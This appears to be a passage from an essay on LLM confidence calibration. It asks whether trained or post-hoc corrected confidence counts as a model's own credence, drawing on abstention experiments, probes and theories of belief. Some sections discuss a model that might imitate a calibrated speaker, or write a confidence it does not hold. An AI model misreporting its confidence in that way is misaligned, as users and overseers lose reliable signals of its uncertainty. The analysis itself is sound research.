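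A fixed map outside the model cannot by itself guide the model's choices, because the model doesn't receive the corrected number. A program can withhold answers whose corrected confidence is too low, but then the program, not the model, is using the number. A developer could also put the corrected number in the prompt, and the model might act on it, much as a person might act on someone else's estimate.

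The confidence a model writes itself does not automatically guide its choices either. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost $\lambda$ points and declining scored zero. Answering is better than declining when the chance of being right is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100. They varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, and on two easier sets. The models kept answering almost everything, and telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

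The table shows results on Humanity's Last Exam for penalties of 10 or more, with points rescaled to be comparable across penalties. In the last column, a program applied the threshold to the model's stated confidence.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Choices that fit the stated confidence | Points, model decides | Points, program decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
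| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | 76% | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |

The program did much better with the models' own numbers than the models did, but it still scored below the zero that a model would get by declining every question. Wang and colleagues conclude that models have useful information about their uncertainty but don't act on it. They acknowledge that the stated number may not be the model's real confidence, in which case its choices might fit some other internal estimate.

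This seems to contradict Kumaran and colleagues' finding that confidence strongly predicts when a model abstains. The prompt probably explains part of the difference. When they let the model decide freely whether to abstain, they warned it that some questions might have no correct option and that it was better to be safe than sorry. GPT-4o then declined 57% of the questions, and its choices implied a threshold of about 77% on the temperature-scaled confidence. When they instead gave explicit thresholds, the wording that worked for GPT-4o failed with Gemma 3 27B, which declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. They wrote twenty paraphrases, and with thirteen of them Gemma declined more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. Evidently, a model whose confidence can guide abstention may still not use it when the request is worded slightly differently.

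None of these models had training aimed at calibrated confidence. The closest experiment on a model that did is by Wu and colleagues. They tried to train refusal at a stated threshold, and when that failed, they left the decision to a program. They measured how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improved, over all thresholds, when the program could withhold answers. On BeyondAIME, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the logarithm of the improvement was 0.806 for their 4-billion-parameter model and 0.207 for GPT-5. The trained confidence is clearly good enough for deciding when to abstain, but in this system the model itself doesn't use it that way. The failed attempt came from a separate training run, so it doesn't show whether a model with well-trained confidence would act on it if asked.

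Damani and colleagues also sampled several answers from the RLCR model and had a program weight each answer's vote by its stated confidence. This was more accurate than an ordinary majority vote, on average over seven datasets.

There is also indirect evidence that training can connect confidence to behaviour. After training, Jang and colleagues' models began to check their work when their confidence was low, and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' Mistral model began to decline some questions. Neither result shows that confidence caused the change. A hard question could lower a model's stated confidence and, separately, lead it to write a longer solution.

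### Could training loosen the link to behaviour?

The confidence a model states before any calibration training may already be tied to its choices. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), four models answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence without being told that a further choice would follow. They later saw their answers again and chose whether to show each one to a user or say "I don't know". Confidence ratings in words predicted this choice better than they predicted correctness, by a median AUROC difference of 0.13. For temperature-scaled token probabilities, the median difference was 0.02.

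Kumaran then removed the part of the stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, but it predicted correctness hardly better than chance. In Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the internal state just after the answer contained information about that later decision. The direction that tracked the decision was almost at right angles to the one that tracked correctness.

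Kumaran concludes that stated confidence is better understood as readiness to commit to an answer than as an estimate of correctness. But a badly informed credence would also predict commitment better than correctness. An overconfident investor's certainty predicts what she buys much better than it predicts how the shares perform, and it is still her degree of belief. So the result doesn't count against treating the untrained number as the model's own confidence, and if anything supports it.

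A reward such as RLCR's pushes the model's stated confidence towards correctness, but it doesn't require the state behind the model's later choices to change. Training might shift both, or it might leave that state alone and teach the model to report something more accurate instead. In the second case, the trained number would be better calibrated than the overconfident one it replaced, but less the model's own. None of the experiments described here measured both the stated confidence and the state behind later choices before and after calibration training.

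### Agreement among a model's confidences

Damani and colleagues tested whether the RLCR model's confidence stays the same when the model reconsiders an answer. They held the solution fixed, had the model write several analyses of its uncertainty, and compared the resulting confidence estimates. The estimates varied little on most questions across the seven datasets, and averaging them improved the Brier score only modestly.

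That is a mild test, because the request was identical each time. Harder tests change the form of the question, and there the evidence for trained confidence is less encouraging. Steyvers and colleagues found that training a model to rate its answers mostly didn't help it compare them. Confidence can also be stable without being the model's own. For example, a fixed map that sends every score to 55% gives the same result however the question is worded. With fixed maps whose output varies with the score, a rewording that changes the model's score also changes the corrected score.

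Confidence in rival answers is more informative. When only one answer can be right, these confidences should add up to no more than 1, and to exactly 1 only if the model is sure that one of its answers is right. RLCR's totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA and above 1 on other datasets. The HotpotQA totals are notable because the reward never compares two answers to the same question.

A model can pass this test without weighing the rival answers against each other, though. At most one of them can be right, so their true chances of being right can't add up to more than 1, and a model that has learned the right confidence for each kind of answer will pass. An accurate enough external classifier would pass too, and nobody would take its estimates for the answering model's beliefs.

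Totals near 1 may be slightly too high. If the confidence in each answer matched its true chance of being right, the average total would equal the share of questions for which at least one sampled answer was right. The RLCR model answered only 62% of HotpotQA questions correctly, and some questions lacked the paragraphs needed to answer them, so on many questions probably none of its answers was right. The model's ECE there was still only 0.03, but ECE gives most weight to the answers a model writes most often, so it can miss excess confidence in rare ones.

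The totals above 1 on unfamiliar datasets are harder to explain. Damani and colleagues note that the trained model can still give high confidence to several contradictory answers. If its confidence scores reflected one underlying view of the question, high confidence in one answer should mean low confidence in the others on any dataset. The failure suggests much of the consistency on HotpotQA was specific to that task.

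A fixed map can't reliably repair such conflicts, because it adjusts each confidence separately. It may remove a conflict between rival answers by lowering their confidences from 80% and 60% to 50% and 40%, but it will also lower an 80% whose only rival had 20%, where there was no conflict. A program that has all the answers can divide each confidence by the total, but the results then always add up to 100%, so their consistency isn't evidence about the model.

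The remaining test is whether confidence responds to evidence. A fixed recalibration map responds to new evidence only if the model's own score does. Training can make confidence respond even when that score would not. Some of RLCR's HotpotQA training questions lacked paragraphs needed for the answer, so the model could earn more reward by lowering its confidence on them. The predictor that Kadavath and colleagues trained became far more confident when they added a relevant article. But an external classifier that reads the prompt can respond in the same way. To differ from such a classifier, trained confidence would have to respond to evidence that only the model has, and the work on privileged access found little sign of that.

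### Could the model be copying a calibrated speaker?

Lin and colleagues raised this worry when they trained GPT-3 to state its confidence. They call a model honest if it can communicate everything it represents internally and does not misrepresent any of it. By that standard, a calibrated model could still be dishonest, because it could imitate a calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs.

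One reply is that people and GPT-3 find different questions hard, so copying people's doubts would give the wrong confidence levels. The model could learn calibration by imitation only if it copied someone who knew how often GPT-3 was right.

When a developer measures the model's accuracy, fits a recalibration map and trains the model to write the result, the model is copying the developer. The worry that the model is only imitating therefore applies more to methods that supply target confidences than to RLCR, whose reward supplies none. But in the version of RLCR with a warm-up stage, the model first learned from another model's analyses of uncertainty, so it partly learned that model's way of expressing doubt.

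Lin and colleagues also reply that a model that stays calibrated on diverse questions is unlikely to be misrepresenting its confidence. To support this, they looked for information about correctness in GPT-3 before the calibration training. They fitted a linear probe to its embeddings (lists of numbers representing each question and answer) to predict whether the answer was right. The probe's Brier score on the Multiply-divide questions was 0.140, compared with 0.127 for GPT-3 trained to state its confidence in words and 0.153 for a constant prediction. On the Multi-answer questions, the scores were 0.312, 0.290 and 0.341, respectively.

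The probe beat the constant on both sets, so the embeddings already contained some of the information. But the advantage is small, and the embeddings may encode only how hard each question is. The reply also depends on the model's internal representation being accurate. If a model internally treats an answer as nearly certain but has learned to write "60%", the calibrated statement misrepresents its internal confidence.

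How a model learned to express confidence doesn't by itself settle whether that confidence is its own. Children learn what "probably" means by copying adults, but their doubts are still their own. A speaker who means "probably" differs from an actor who recites it in what each goes on to do, so the question again depends on whether the model's stated confidence guides its behaviour.

### A new credence or an old one?

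Lin and colleagues believed that fine-tuning had taught GPT-3 to express uncertainty it already had. Training might instead create a new credence. The fine-tuning experiments by Slocum and colleagues make this plausible. Before fine-tuning, their model did not believe that cakes should be baked at 450 °F, but afterwards it often treated the claim much as it treated ordinary knowledge.

A weather forecaster might learn that it rained on only 70% of the days for which she forecast 80%. She might still feel 80% sure on such days but write "70%" to satisfy her employer. If someone then offered her a bet worth taking only when the chance of rain is above 75%, she would take it. Alternatively, after months of feedback, she might feel only 70% sure when she sees the same clouds, and she would turn the bet down. That 70% would be as much her own as the 80% was, even though feedback produced it.

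A credence created by training can still belong to the trained model. But if the trained model writes "60%" and acts accordingly, that is no evidence that the original model held a credence of 60% while writing "90%". Finding out whether the original model was misreporting its confidence requires studying that model.

The comparison with the forecaster is imperfect. She can remember the feedback, give it as her reason and reconsider if the rainfall records turn out to be wrong. Training changes a model's weights without leaving a record that the model can consult. This difference matters if owning a credence requires being able to defend it. But people also learn to judge distances or recognize faces from feedback they have forgotten, and those judgements are still theirs.

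Philosophers have proposed rules for how a rational person's credences should change with evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, do not require training to follow these rules. They say it is far from clear how stable a model's beliefs should be while training is changing its weights, and they note that philosophers disagree more about rules for change over time than about rules for a single moment.

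### What theories of belief imply

On representational views, a belief is an internal state that represents the world and plays a particular role in producing behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein look for such states inside the model because the usual methods for people are hard to apply. An economist can pay someone according to the Brier score of her forecasts, but a model can't receive the money and might not care about it. Researchers can, however, read and alter every number inside a model. They propose four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

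- *Accuracy*: it is mostly right where the model ought to know the answer. For credences, a proper scoring rule measures this.
- *Coherence*: it roughly obeys logic and the laws of probability, and survives rewording.
- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading it works across subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on it to decide what to write, so altering it changes the output in the expected way.

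Under these standards, the analyst's 60% is not a belief of the model, because it exists only outside the model. But a fixed recalibration map could be part of the right method for reading the model's beliefs. A probe also needs a formula to turn a hidden state into a probability, and nobody thinks the formula makes the result the analyst's opinion. The obstacle is that the right map can vary by subject. In Shen's experiments, the same model needed very different temperatures for school science and TruthfulQA. A method that needs a new scale for each subject is more likely to be adjusting to the questions than recovering one credence.

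Trained-in confidence does not automatically count as the model's own, because the standards apply to the state that produces the written text, not to the text itself. Kumaran and colleagues found a candidate in the untrained Gemma 3 27B, a state that forms just after the answer and influences the confidence the model states. If calibration training made such a state more accurate and the model kept using it, the trained confidence would qualify as the model's own. If training changed only how the state is converted into a written number, the confidence would not qualify, for the same reason that the edited final layer does not.

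The accuracy standard favours calibrated candidates. Herrmann and Levinstein want beliefs to help explain why a model succeeds, so they see little point in calling a representation a belief if it is inaccurate and makes no difference to performance. They start with true beliefs and hope to extend the method to systematic errors later. That is a sensible way to find beliefs, but someone who uses it to decide between an overconfident credence and a calibrated one has partly assumed the answer.

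Other views tie belief to behaviour. Dispositionalists hold that believing something is being disposed to act, and perhaps to think and feel, in certain ways. Interpretationists hold that a system believes whatever the best interpretation of its behaviour attributes to it. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) surveys these views and representational ones, and concludes that almost all of them allow language agents and related systems to have beliefs.

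On a behavioural view, the trained number is the model's own if it predicts and explains what the model does. Smolin and Wilder test for belief in this purely predictive sense, and accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that models believe anything. Their results suggest that behaviour reveals more than Herrmann and Levinstein expected in 2024. But we can infer a model's credences from its behaviour only by assuming something about its goals. A model that answers despite a penalty of 100 points acts as if it were at least 99% sure, or as if it didn't care about the points. The models that Wang and colleagues tested stated far lower confidence than 99%, and their choices alone can't show which explanation is right.

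On behavioural views, where belief is whatever best explains behaviour, a confidence corrected post hoc can also belong to the whole system even though it doesn't belong to the model inside. Suppose a program lowers the model's 90% confidence to 60% and withholds the answer when a user requires 75%. Together, the model and program behave as a believer with a credence of 60% would. Whether the correction is trained in or applied from outside then matters much less than whether we count the model or the whole system as the believer.

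Models may also have no credences, which Keeling and Street consider a live possibility. Some dispositionalists think belief involves dispositions to have conscious experiences, so for them the answer depends on whether models can have any. If models have no credences, neither method can recover one, and a trained model that writes "60%" is producing a useful sentence about its error rate. The sentence can still be well calibrated, and a user can rely on it as one relies on the failure rate printed on a machine. It would only stop making sense to call the model honest or dishonest about its confidence, since it would have no degree of belief to misreport.
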